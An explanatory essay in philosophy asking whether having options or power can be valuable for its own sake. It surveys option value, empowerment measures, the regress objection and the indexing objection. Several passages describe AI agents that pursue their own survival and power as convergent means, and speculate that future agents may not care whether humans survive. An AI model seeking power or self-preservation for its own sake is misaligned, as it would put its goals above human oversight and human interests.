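# Can having options be a final value? The regress objection and the indexing objection

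## Options, option value and final value

An option is an action or outcome that an agent could bring about if it chose to. People often want more options than they will ever use. For example, they learn a language without plans to travel, or save more money than they need for any purchase they have in mind. Most theories of value explain this wish by what the options might lead to. Some philosophers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence think that having options is also valuable for its own sake, or that power is, meaning an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

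Views on which having options is a final value face two objections. The regress objection is that options are worth having only for some eventual use, so something other than options must be valuable for its own sake. The indexing objection is that if power is useful for almost any goal, each agent has a reason to want power for itself, but this gives it no reason to preserve the power of others, including humans.

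### Options and option value

All the options open to one agent at one time make up its option set, which economists also call a menu or an opportunity set. Suppose a traveller is buying a train ticket on Monday to visit her sister on Friday, but her sister may have to work that day. For the same seat, she can buy a cheap non-refundable ticket or a more expensive one that she can return for a refund at any time before departure. With the refundable ticket, her option set on Friday contains travelling and staying at home with her money back. The cheap ticket replaces the second option with staying at home without a refund. The option value of the refund is the most she would sensibly pay for this difference, which is what it is worth to her to keep the choice open rather than commit now.

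The value of the right to a refund depends on the traveller's situation. It is worth nothing to her if she is certain to go, or if she is in doubt but will learn nothing more before the train leaves. In the second case, she will face the same decision on Friday that she faced on Monday.

Economists began studying the value of having options by looking at public services and wild land. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, considered services such as national parks and hospitals, which people use infrequently and unpredictably and which are hard to expand again once shut down. Someone who may never need a hospital can still want it to be available. Weisbrod called this "option demand" and argued that it may justify a subsidy where users' fees alone would not keep the service open.

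Ten years later Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and in the same year Claude Henry, worked out a different notion, for decisions that nobody can reverse. A farmer who clears a forest today cannot have the forest back tomorrow, whereas one who leaves it standing can still clear it later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the quantity they introduced as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model. In simplified notation, let P be the future benefit of the preserved forest and D the future benefit of the developed land, with both uncertain at present. The option value is

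$$E[\max(P, D)] - \max(E[P], E[D])$$

where E stands for expected value, the average over what may happen, weighted by probability. The first term is what a decision-maker can expect if she leaves the forest standing, learns which benefit is larger, and takes that one. The second term is what she can expect if she also leaves it standing for now but fixes its later use in advance, on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because someone who waits to decide can always do what she would have fixed on anyway. (What the forest yields during the wait enters the full decision separately, so a positive option value does not by itself show that waiting is best.) Fisher stresses that postponement has this value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting, which is the point about the traveller's Friday in general form.

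Environmental economists also use "option value" for the difference between the most that people would pay in advance for access to something and the benefit they expect from it on average. This difference depends on their attitude to risk and can be negative. But in all these uses, options are valuable because of what somebody may later do or obtain with them. A person can accept all of this economics and still ask whether having options has any further value.

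### Final value and intrinsic value

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, while instrumental value is the value it has because it helps to bring about something else. A train ticket and the train ride both have instrumental value for a traveller visiting her sister, since the ticket gets her onto the train and the ride takes her to her sister. If she says that time with her sister is worth having for its own sake, she claims that it has final value.

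Writers on AI usually say "terminal" where philosophers say "final". Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives a simple test for distinguishing terminal from instrumental values. A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, so he values the drug instrumentally. His wish that she live does not depend on any belief about penicillin. Yudkowsky then sketches an idealised decision-maker that assigns a utility to each possible outcome and a probability to each outcome given each action. Only outcomes have utilities of their own, and an action is worth the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In a model like this, an agent values options terminally if it counts having them as part of the outcome and gives that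 part its own utility. An agent that merely finds options useful needs no separate utility for them, since the probabilities already reflect their usefulness.

Many philosophers say "intrinsic value" when they mean final value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that this confuses two distinctions. The first is between valuing a thing for its own sake (final value) and valuing it for the sake of something else (instrumental value). The second is between the value a thing has in itself (intrinsic value) and the value it gets from another source (extrinsic value). Her example is a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a plastic parka that kept out the cold better, so they do not want it merely as a means to warmth, yet its value owes a good deal to the place such coats have in human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic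 Value* (2002) adds a case from Shelly Kagan, the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. If that pen is valuable for its own sake, this is because of what Lincoln did with it, and an identical pen he never used would lack that value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, state the claim behind such cases, which is that some final values are not intrinsic.

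Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts Korsgaard's separation but finds both sides of it incomplete. One gap is that Korsgaard counts "instrumental" only among the ways people value things, when it is also a way things have value. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew of it. A miser, by contrast, values money for its own sake, although its value is instrumental. Money is about as close to a pure stock of options as anything people own, so the miser's case suggests that wanting options for their own sake does not prove they have final value.

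An option is a relation between an agent and something the agent could do, and it disappears if either is missing. It would be odd to look for its value in its internal properties, as one might with a pleasant experience, unless the value belongs to the whole state of affairs of someone's having the option. A defender of options does not need to settle this. She needs to show only that having options has final value, which on Korsgaard's scheme can come from outside the thing that has it.

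A thing's final value may even come from its usefulness. Korsgaard remarked that people value certain luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but only if the instruments are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways A can have value as a means to B. If A's value only passes on the value of B, it is not final. If A has value in its own right because it is a means to B, whatever B is worth, that value is both instrumental and final. Whether anything has this second kind of value is open to dispute, and the encyclopedia adds the qualification "if the idea is coherent". If options can have it, the claim that they are useful is compatible with the claim that they have final value.

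### Whose options, and options to do what

Having an option is close enough to being free to do something that an analysis of freedom also applies to it. Political philosophers had long divided freedom into a negative kind, "freedom from", and a positive kind, "freedom to". MacCallum (1967) argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* that freedom is always a single three-part relation, in which an agent x is free from an obstacle y to do or become z. Speakers often leave out a part, but they make sense only if the context supplies it. "Free beer" mentions no agent, and means that people may drink the beer without paying for it. "Freedom of choice" mentions no obstacle, and in politics listeners mostly think of the law.

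"Freedom from hunger" is harder to fit the formula because it mentions nothing that anyone is free to do. MacCallum imagines a dieter who likes feeling hungry because it tells him he is losing weight, and a man on hunger strike. The orators who promised a world free from hunger wanted one where no economic or political barriers kept people from getting enough food to prevent hunger, not one where these two were fed against their will. Spelled out this way, the phrase specifies who is free, from what, and to do what. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Skinner counted the belief in a single formula for freedom among the most widely accepted claims in the field, and traced its popularity largely to MacCallum's article.

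The definition of an option determines what can fill the second place. No law forbids MacCallum's Smith to leave the country, but he may have no money for the passage, or may have promised someone to stay. Without the money he could not leave even if he chose to, so leaving is not one of his options. The promise does not remove leaving from his options, though it may make leaving wrong.

"Options are valuable", however, leaves the first and third places unspecified. The third place is for what the options are options to do. One might fill it with particular things the agent has reason to do, such as visiting a sister, or with anything whatever, so that the value grows with the range of things the agent could do, including things it will never want to do. Proponents of the regress objection focus on this place and want it filled with something worth doing or having apart from the further options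 it opens up.

The index of a value specifies whose options or power count, which might be the speaker's, each agent's taken separately, or everyone's. The indexing objection is that arguments from the usefulness of power specify the wrong index. Whose options count is a separate question from which options have final value. Someone could hold that options of every sort have final value, even those that serve no purpose, and still care only about her own.

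### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

Moral philosophers have a standard way of sorting reasons by their index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains it with a telephone call. I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is at bottom that the call would make *someone* happy, then her being my friend is incidental, and I would have had just as much reason to phone a stranger whom the call would please as much. If the reason is that it would make *my friend* happy, then a stranger's equal pleasure does not give me the same reason. Thomas Nagel's test, from 1970, is to write out the general principle behind the reason and see whether the condition in it refers back to the agent who has the reason. For options, the two principles would read as follows, with p standing for any person and A for anything p could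 promote:

- If A would give someone more options, then p has reason to promote A.
- If A would give p more options, then p has reason to promote A.

A reason under the first principle is agent-neutral, meaning it is the same for everyone. A reason under the second is agent-relative, because its full statement refers back to the agent who has it. Both principles apply to every person, but only the first gives every person the same aim. Under the second, Ann has reason to promote Ann's options and Ben has reason to promote Ben's, so their aims conflict if they compete for one job or one piece of land. Derek Parfit, who introduced the present terms in 1984, described agent-relative theories as those that give different agents different aims. The usual example is ethical egoism, on which each person has reason to promote only his or her own welfare. The usual contrast is utilitarianism, on which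 welfare counts no matter whose it is.

Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. A mother's reason to widen *her* children's prospects is agent-relative because it refers back to her. And a principle can be agent-neutral while leaving many agents out. For example, "if A would give human beings more options, then p has reason to promote A" passes Nagel's test for neutrality, although it counts only humans' options. Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to distinguish agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons. Nagel looked for the reference back to the agent in the general principle, while Philip Pettit looked for it in the full statement of the reason. Both methods classify the two principles about options the same way.

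Similarly, something can have final value for one person without being a good thing overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that John's health may be good *for John*, and not merely as a means to something else, while someone who knows John to be a villain denies that it is a good thing that he is healthy. Likewise, each agent's options might be good for that agent, without being a means to anything further, and it would still be an open question whether anyone else had a reason to care.

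The indexing objection also draws on the idea of instrumental convergence, from the literature on AI. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of an agent that places no final value on its own survival. In a wide range of conditions, it will still have reason to survive, because it can then keep working towards its goal. Later theorems about power-seeking make a related claim precise for agents in simple mathematical environments. In both cases, what is useful to the agent is its own survival or its own power. Two agents with different goals can reason this way equally well, and each will put itself in the first place of MacCallum's relation.

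## Accounts that make options or power the final value

Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, and it leaves agents' final goals as they are. Some writers have gone further and put options or power in the place of the final goal. Three claims tend to run together in their work:

- The explanatory claim is that a drive for options or power explains most of what people value.
- The evaluative claim is that options or power are what is finally good.
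- The design claim is that engineers should give an artificial agent options or power as its goal.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A biologist could think that evolution gave people a drive for power but that only happiness is good. An engineer could program a robot to keep its options open because it then learns faster, without having any opinion about what is good. The regress objection applies to the evaluative claim. The indexing objection also applies to the design claim, since engineers have to decide whose options the agent will pursue.

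### Universal instrumental values and goal system zero

In 2008 Roko Mijic, a writer on transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology), proposed that people adopt as final values whatever nearly all agents would pursue as means. He called these "universal instrumental values". For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and an agent that wants to end disease have different final values, but both will want energy, accurate beliefs and the ability to get from place to place. Mijic also counted creativity as a universal instrumental value.

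The objectivity of this approach attracted him. Lists of things that are good in themselves seem to depend on who draws them up. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure and knowledge, and an agent that cares only about paperclips would want none of these for its own sake. But people who agree on how to weight the possible agents and how to sort actions into kinds will reach the same answer about how many agents would find a thing useful. If ethics needs a starting point that does not favour one kind of mind, the means that nearly every mind wants are a natural candidate.

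Yudkowsky criticised the proposal on 22 August 2008. According to the summary in a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, he argued that people who consider changing their morals always judge the change by standards they already hold. Mijic came to agree, and conceded that wanting one's values to be universal is itself a preference, which others can reject. He gave up on objective morality, though he thought that some sets of values might still count as "objectively canonical". The concession removes his reason for thinking that everyone should adopt universal instrumental values, but someone who happens to prefer widely shared means can still treat them as final.

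Mijic did not make the design claim. He thought it far too dangerous to write new philosophical ideas into the goals of a self-improving AI, and wanted engineers to encode the values people already have. He held that the shared means need no further purpose. He said less about whose capability counts. When a commenter pointed out that agents with opposed aims would want capability for their own side, Mijic explained that he meant agents "considered in isolation".

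Richard Hollerith, who said he had been thinking along these lines for longer than Mijic, called his version "goal system zero". Its first aim is to make the process that carries out goals more secure and robust, which Hollerith expected to involve vast computations and machines leaving Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Its second is to improve that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. Both are final aims in goal system zero, whereas an ordinary agent protects itself and learns about the world so that it can do something else.

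Hollerith discussed it as a possible goal system for a superintelligence, so he combined a claim about what is valuable with a claim about what goals to design into one. The security and knowledge belong to the process that implements the goals, whoever or whatever carries it out, and neither aim refers to people.

### Empowerment as a measure of options

Mijic and Hollerith gave no way to measure an agent's capability, but a measure already existed in research on robots and simulated organisms. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, wanted a goal that designers would not have to rewrite for every new task. They noticed that chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available. In each case, the agent becomes able to do many different things. They called this ability empowerment and defined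 it with information theory.

Suppose an agent carries out a sequence of actions *a* and then receives a sensor reading *s*. Let p(a) be the probability that it chooses the sequence *a*, and p(s|a) the probability that *s* follows. The agent's empowerment is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

Here I(A;S) is the mutual information between actions and readings, which is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about what the agent did. The denominator is the overall probability of the reading *s*. The world determines p(s|a), and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. Engineers call this maximum channel capacity, the most information that a telephone line or radio link can carry. In this case, the channel runs from the agent's actions to its own later sensor.

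Imagine a robot in a hall with four doors. Each door leads with certainty to a different room, and the robot can tell the rooms apart. Suppose it picks each door with probability 1/4. Each room then has an overall probability of 1/4, and each of the four terms in the sum is

$$\tfrac14 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1/4} = \tfrac14 \times 2 = \tfrac12$$

so the total is 2 bits. With eight doors and eight rooms, each term is 1/8 × 3, and the total is 3 bits. An even spread over the rooms gives the maximum, so in general N distinguishable states that the agent can reach with certainty give log₂ N bits, and doubling the number of states adds one bit.

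If two of the eight doors open into the same room, the robot can reach only seven different states, and its empowerment falls to about 2.81 bits. If it cannot tell any of the rooms apart, or if every door sends it to a random room, its empowerment is zero, however many doors there are. A robot that always takes the first door still has 3 bits, because the maximum depends only on what it could do. This fits the ordinary idea that people still have the options they do not use.

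Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for agents in simple grid worlds. On an empty grid, an agent that can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some paths and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, each final position of the agent can occur with several positions of the box, and empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The same formula covers all these cases, without a separate term for boxes. A predator would also affect empowerment, because once it has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect and empowerment drops to zero.

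If effects are measured at the sensor, an agent can score highly by standing in front of a mirror, where it sees everything it does, without having much control over anything else. Later researchers therefore often measure effects on the future state of the world instead. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell 2022) uses cryptocurrency to illustrate a problem with that version. Anyone with a keyboard could type certain short strings of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars. A formula that counts every possible string treats this money as already within reach, although nobody could work out which strings to type. Whether typing the right string is one of a person's options depends on whether "could" covers actions that the person has no feasible way of finding.

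The formula contains no term for how good any state is, so a robot whose doors lead to eight prison cells, each painted a different colour, has as much empowerment as one whose doors lead to eight different gardens. It counts options to reach any states the agent can tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that empowerment helps organisms survive, and that someone who does not know what to do should seek more control as a rule of thumb. They did not claim that it is finally good, and their summary of the goal, "everything else being equal, keep your options open", allows for other goals that give reasons to choose differently. They had in mind the options of the agent doing the calculating, but the mathematics works equally well if A stands for somebody else's actions, so whoever applies the formula has to supply the index by deciding whose options count.

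### Cannell's reduction of human values

Cannell used empowerment to defend the explanatory claim. Evolution selects for reproduction, but a human being reproduces decades after birth. He puts the interval at about 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, and argues that no brain running on 20 watts could plan its infancy by working out the effects on its eventual number of descendants. Evolution could instead build in a nearer goal, such as power, that serves reproduction along almost any path. On this view, the drives for knowledge, status, self-actualisation, curiosity and fun are all ways of pursuing empowerment. Video games, for instance, would be fun because they give players an exaggerated experience of growing more powerful.

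Some evidence fits this account. Cannell points to experiments in which artificial agents driven only by approximations of empowerment learned to use keys, open doors, escape predators and walk. He also cites work by Brendon Matusch, Jimmy Ba and Danijar Hafner as showing that empowerment and related measures are better than the games' own scores at explaining how people play games. The experiments with artificial agents show that a drive for power can produce intelligent-looking behaviour, but they are far from showing that human behaviour comes from such a drive. The result about people is more relevant, but players who already have food, company and safety may explore a game in ways that reveal little about what they want from life.

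Cannell admits exceptions, which is why his title says "almost". He argues that organisms that wanted only empowerment would never mate, so sexual attraction must be a separate drive. So must the related drives of empathy, love and altruism, which tie people to their families and allies. In the discussion under his essay, he added some short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. He excluded an expensive dinner with friends, which he regards as mostly an exchange of financial power for social power. He likewise describes a deep-sea submarine trip as buying knowledge and a good story. Redescriptions like these make the theory hard to test. Nearly anything people enjoy leaves them with a memory, a skill or a friend, and without a separate measure of how much power each brings, a critic cannot tell whether a pleasure is a real exception or an exchange of one kind of power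 for another.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that its central claim could mean two things. The first is that the genome makes people want empowerment, and they learn during their lives that status, curiosity and fun help them get it. The second is that the genome makes people want status, fun and so on directly, and that these wants spread because they tended to bring power and, through power, descendants. Byrnes accepts the second and rejects the first, because children and young animals play and explore long before they could have learned that this will make them more powerful. On the second reading, people want to have fun and to avoid suffering as ends in themselves.

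Cannell largely agreed with the second reading. He made a partial exception for things like money, whose usefulness people grasp so quickly that they may also have a more direct sense of what gives them power. Under the second reading, the explanatory claim does not support the evaluative one. It explains how people came to want fun, but power can help explain why people want something without being what they want. Most people who enjoy sweet food do not want calories for their own sake, although their ancestors evolved to like it because of the calories.

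The two still disagree about which values matter for the future. Cannell expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the least stable, and the most likely to change if people outgrow their biology. He calls empowerment the only "timeless" value, because it is a means to all the others. Byrnes answers that the values Cannell is willing to give up are the ones that decide what the future will contain. Agents aiming for a civilisation devoted to pleasure, a paperclip factory or a varied society of free people would all want power at the start, and would differ only in what they used it for. Byrnes grants that human values may well drift, but says that people care a great deal about how they drift.

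Cannell also sketched an argument in mathematical form. Let V(wₜ) be how good the state of the world w at time t is by a person's own values, and P(wₜ) how much power the person has in it. Let β be a discount factor between 0 and 1, where a value close to 1 means that the person cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present. He claims that, for a wide class of values, a plan that maximises

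$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t P(w_t)$$

comes ever closer to a plan that maximises the same sum with V in place of P, as β approaches 1. If so, someone with a long enough horizon can pursue power without knowing what they will eventually value. He grants that this fails for some values, including those of a person who wants to die. Even where it holds, V remains the standard that makes power worth pursuing, and P is a convenient substitute for it. So Cannell's answer to "for what?" is whatever the person turns out to want in the long run. His answer to "for whom?" changes with the claim. In the explanation of human values each organism seeks its own power, whereas his proposal for AI is that it should seek power for humans.

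One reader of the essay defended the evaluative claim, calling empowerment "also an end in itself". The reader argued that being empowered is fun and a relief from everyday worries, which suggests that the enjoyment is the end, rather than the empowerment. The same reader thought power earned by one's own efforts was much better than power received from others. That preference is agent-relative, and an AI handing out power could not easily satisfy it.

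### Agency and growing intelligence as the only final good

Other writers make the evaluative claim without basing it on human psychology. Pumo, in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, starts by looking for a standard of welfare that would apply to any intelligent being, including one with no conscious experience. Pumo chooses agency over pleasure because a being that feels nothing can still have agency. The essay concludes that "what is good for agents is more agency", which to the individual agent looks like having more choices. Chase Carter, who edited and introduced the essay, describes it as extremely speculative.

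The theory gives a choice more weight if its effects spread further through the world, and it allows closing some choices if this opens many more. Pumo applies this to the complaint that nobody consents to being born. Every birth would be wrong under a rule that required consent for everything, but a birth can be right under a rule that maximises choice, because it opens up so many choices. People may also choose things that seem to defeat the aim of maximising choice, such as living as a medieval peasant in a simulation with no memory of any other life. Pumo would allow this as long as something outside the simulation regularly wakes them and asks whether they want to continue.

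Pumo also denies that agency adds up person by person. If all the cells of a human body were separated and each kept alive in its own box, with a simulated environment that offered it every choice a cell can handle, even infinitely many boxes could not do what one human being can do, because the cells would no longer work together. Similarly, a society of free people has more possible futures than a society of slaves, and people who cooperate can open up choices for one another. Pumo therefore wants to maximise the agency of the whole connected system.

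Pumo can therefore answer an agent that wants to turn everyone into paperclips and calls that its choice. The paperclip goal has negative value because it would destroy far more choice than it exercises, and its value falls further as the agent becomes more capable. The best response would be to remove the goal and save the rest of the mind. If nobody can do that, Pumo accepts destroying the whole mind to protect less capable beings whose goals leave room for others.

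Pumo's answer to "for whom?" is therefore agent-neutral, but it does not treat individuals equally. If only some can be saved, then under the theory the more intelligent have priority because they open more possibilities for everyone, and beings that others can easily copy or replace count for less. On "for what?", Pumo argues that more choice is a better way to get virtually anything anyone could want. This argument is instrumental, so a reader could accept it and still think that final value lies in the things people want.

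A 2026 forum essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, gives growing intelligence the role that Pumo gives agency. It argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that agents of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The writer accepts that an extremely intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect competition and self-improvement to produce one. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, the writer argues that things agents first want as means tend to become ends, and that intelligence is the highest of these ends because it improves all other means.

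The argument is that keeping a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so an agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep translating it into new terms. The agent also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while competing with agents that pursue capability directly. The writer accepts the objection that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources for as long as they are useful, without valuing either for its own sake, but thinks that over a long competition, goals that aim directly at intelligence and keeping options open will survive better than goals that treat them only as means.

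Nobody yet has the facts to settle whether this is so. One possibility, which the essay calls "the real crux", is that an agent with a narrow goal could win early and suppress all its rivals. The writer replied that keeping such a position would take constant thought. A commenter mentioned ants, which are enormously successful without being clever. The writer answered that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Another critic argued that thinking uses energy, so once there is no new source to discover, the winners might be the simplest machines able to spread and consume what is left. In that case selection would favour less intelligence. The essay lists results that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models that keep their original training targets as their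 understanding of the world changes, but it offers no measurements of its own.

Even if the prediction is correct, a goal that wins a competition may not be worth having. In the discussion, the writer went beyond prediction and made a claim about value: a universe of paperclips would have none, while the growth of intelligence, complexity and agency is the only process we know of that can create new value. When asked what "value" meant, the writer answered that there would be interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. This answer to "for what?" makes intelligence valuable at least partly for the interesting things it produces. "For whom?" has no fixed answer, because the future belongs to whichever agents win, and the writer does not expect them to care whether humans survive.

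## The regress objection

Most writers who treat options or power as the final value also explain what they are good for. Cannell thinks power will get people whatever they turn out to want, and Pumo thinks more choice is a better way to get virtually anything. But if this is why options are worth having, critics reply, the final value must lie in the things that options are good for. In full, the argument is:

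1. People value options for what they can do with them.
2. Something that people value for the sake of another thing gets its value from that other thing.
3. If people value each thing in a chain for the sake of the next, the chain must end in something they value for its own sake.
4. The chain cannot end in more options.
5. Therefore, people value something other than options for its own sake.

For example, a student takes a statistics course because it will give her a choice of jobs. She wants a choice of jobs so that she can have a choice of cities, which she wants so that she can live near her friends. The chain runs through several option sets and ends with spending time with her friends.

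The argument can be about what people value or about what is valuable. If it is about what everyone values, the first premise is false, since a miser wants money whether or not he will ever spend it. A critic can answer that the miser is wrong about what money is worth. To assess the evaluative claim that options are what is finally good, we have to ask what makes options worth having, so "value" in the premises has to mean "rightly value".

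The fourth premise needs no separate defence if the first covers all options. Suppose the student's choice of cities was useful only because it would later give her a choice of countries. The first premise applies to the choice of countries too, so the chain is longer but still has no end. Anyone who thinks the chain can end in options must hold that some options are worth having apart from what people can do with them, and so must reject the first premise.

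### Aristotle's argument for a final end

The idea that such chains must end goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle begins with crafts that serve other crafts, as bridle-making serves riding and cavalry riding serves the general's strategy. People pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher ones. In the second chapter he argues that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, because the series would then be infinite and their desire "empty and vain". He concludes that if we desire one end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of it, that end must be the chief good.

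Many philosophers have accused Aristotle of a logical mistake here. As Green explains in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, they think he starts from the claim that everything people do aims at some good or other, and concludes that there is a single good at which it all aims. The same move would take us from "every child in the school has a birthday" to "there is one day that is every child's birthday". Critics disagree about where the mistake occurs. Some find it in the first sentence of the book, others in the argument about infinity.

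Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, defends the argument about infinity against this charge. On his reading, Aristotle starts by supposing that there is a universal end, for the sake of which we desire everything else, and uses the regress only to show that this end is not itself a means. If we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, we choose at least one thing for no further end. That thing must be the universal end, because we desire everything else for the sake of that end. There cannot be a second universal end, since we would then have to desire the first for the sake of the second.

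*The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* gives a different defence. It compares people's purposes to branching trees, each with a single highest good at the top. Aristotle's argument would then be about one tree at a time, so he could accept several trees and several highest goods.

Critics of options can stay out of this dispute because they need only the claim about infinity, that some things are worth choosing for no further end, and not a single good at which everything aims. The student's friends and someone else's music could both be such things.

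But the claim about infinity has its own problems. Vranas points out that even on his reading, the consequence Aristotle draws does not follow from our choosing everything for the sake of something else. The inference could fail if our choices formed a circle. A labourer might work in order to eat and eat in order to work, and the series would contain only those two things. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, also thinks that Aristotle's claim appears false as it stands, but finds it plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. If he is right, we can infer little from it about what an artificial agent could want.

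Interpreters also disagree about what kind of claim it is. According to *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2*, most have followed Aquinas, who took Aristotle to be proving that human action and desire would be impossible without a final end. The article instead reads the passage as practical advice that rational agents do better to organise their lives around an end they want for its own sake. On this reading, someone could pursue means to further means forever, but would live badly. That is enough to support an objection to the evaluative claim, because a life in which each gain in options served only to bring the next would be a poor candidate for the best life. Some philosophers, however, deny that the chain has to end.

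### Yudkowsky on promoting means to ends

In writing on AI, the standard source for the argument is *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants chocolate from a supermarket a mile away. To get it he must drive, to drive he must get into the car, and to get into the car he needs his keys, so he puts them in his pocket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. The example illustrates the second premise of the regress argument, because once the shop's chocolate is gone, there is no point in driving, opening the car door or carrying the keys.

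Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a shortcut in planning. A planner could in principle evaluate every possible sequence of actions, but there are far too many. If being in the car usually leads to the supermarket, however he got in, he can treat "get into the car" as a goal and work out separately how to reach it. The shortcut sometimes fails. Ripping off the car door with a steam shovel would also put him inside, but nobody who wanted to drive to the supermarket would do it. A sensible planner then drops the shortcut and goes back to the outcomes he cares about.

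Yudkowsky thinks that people handle this well in daily life and badly in abstract discussion. In daily life, they do not open car doors all day for fear of being stuck outside. In abstract discussion, one mistake is to suppose that if B is usually good because it leads to C, we should keep pursuing B when C is no longer available. Another is to suppose that an agent that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless its designer also gave it a final value for eating. An agent that understands what food does will eat. Similarly, an agent that understands what options do will keep them open as long as this is useful, so its designer does not have to make options a final goal.

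In August 2008 Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to Mijic's proposal to adopt widely shared means as final values, in a post later brought back for discussion in *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*. Driving is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties and even making more cars, and nearly every intelligent agent will find travel useful. By Mijic's rule, then, travelling should become a final value, and we should drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had missed this because he considered only means that people find attractive, such as creativity. If so, Mijic was choosing his final values by some other standard, and the claim that nearly all agents share them played little part in his choice.

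A commenter suggested a worse example. Destroying every agent with different goals would be useful to many agents, so Mijic's rule would seem to make this a final value too. Another commenter replied that destroying rivals usually takes too many resources to be worthwhile, and that animals rarely make war on their own species. If that is true, destroying rivals does not belong on the list of shared means, but it would be strange if the case against killing everyone else for its own sake depended on how many resources it took.

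A third commenter had some sympathy for Mijic, arguing that people are curious and enjoy learning how to do things, so driving a car is a value in itself until it becomes boring. This is a fair point about people, but it suggests that the value lies in the novelty or the learning rather than in the ability, which remains after an experienced driver gets bored. The commenter added that a car increases a person's power to do good and to do harm, so it is a good thing if its owner does more good than harm. This fits the first premise well, since the value of the power depends on its use and can be negative.

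### A numerical example

The ordinary measure of option value also depends entirely on what the options lead to. Imagine a woman who runs a market stall and has to order stock for Saturday. It is equally likely to rain or to be sunny. Umbrellas will earn her 10 if it rains and 0 if it is sunny, and sunhats will earn her 0 if it rains and 10 if it is sunny. If she orders either of them today, she can expect

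$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 5$$

If she can wait until she knows the weather, she will order whichever sells, and can expect

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 10$$

The option value of waiting is the difference, 5. The table shows what happens when the payoffs or the options change.

| Her options | Best order today | Waiting | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas or sunhats, each earning 10 in one kind of weather | 5 | 10 | 5 |
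| Umbrellas or sunhats, both earning 10 in any weather | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| As in the first row, or leave the stall shut and earn 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| As in the first row, or rent the stall out for 6 in any weather | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Option value does not measure how many options she has. In the second row she has as many options as in the first, but waiting is worth nothing extra because she will earn 10 whatever she does. In the third row she has one more option than in the first, but she would never use it, so it changes nothing, and neither would any number of others like it. In the last row the additional option is a good one, yet option value falls, because renting out the stall improves what she can get by deciding today and so leaves less to gain by waiting. The new option does her no harm, since waiting is still worth 10.

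The example does not prove that options lack final value, because it assumes that the payoffs include everything that matters. Suppose the stallholder also cares about having the choice for its own sake, and that this is worth 1 to her while she waits. Waiting is then worth 11 in every row, and in the second row she would pay up to 1 for a choice that cannot affect her earnings. The arithmetic works with or without this extra value, so the example shows only that her ordinary reasons for wanting to wait do not require it.

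If people in the position of the second row pay, that does not show that they value choice for its own sake, because they could have other reasons to pay. The stallholder may suspect that her estimates are wrong, or that by Saturday she will care about something besides money. The economist David Kreps proved in 1979 that uncertainty about one's own future tastes can account for a wide range of preferences for larger menus.

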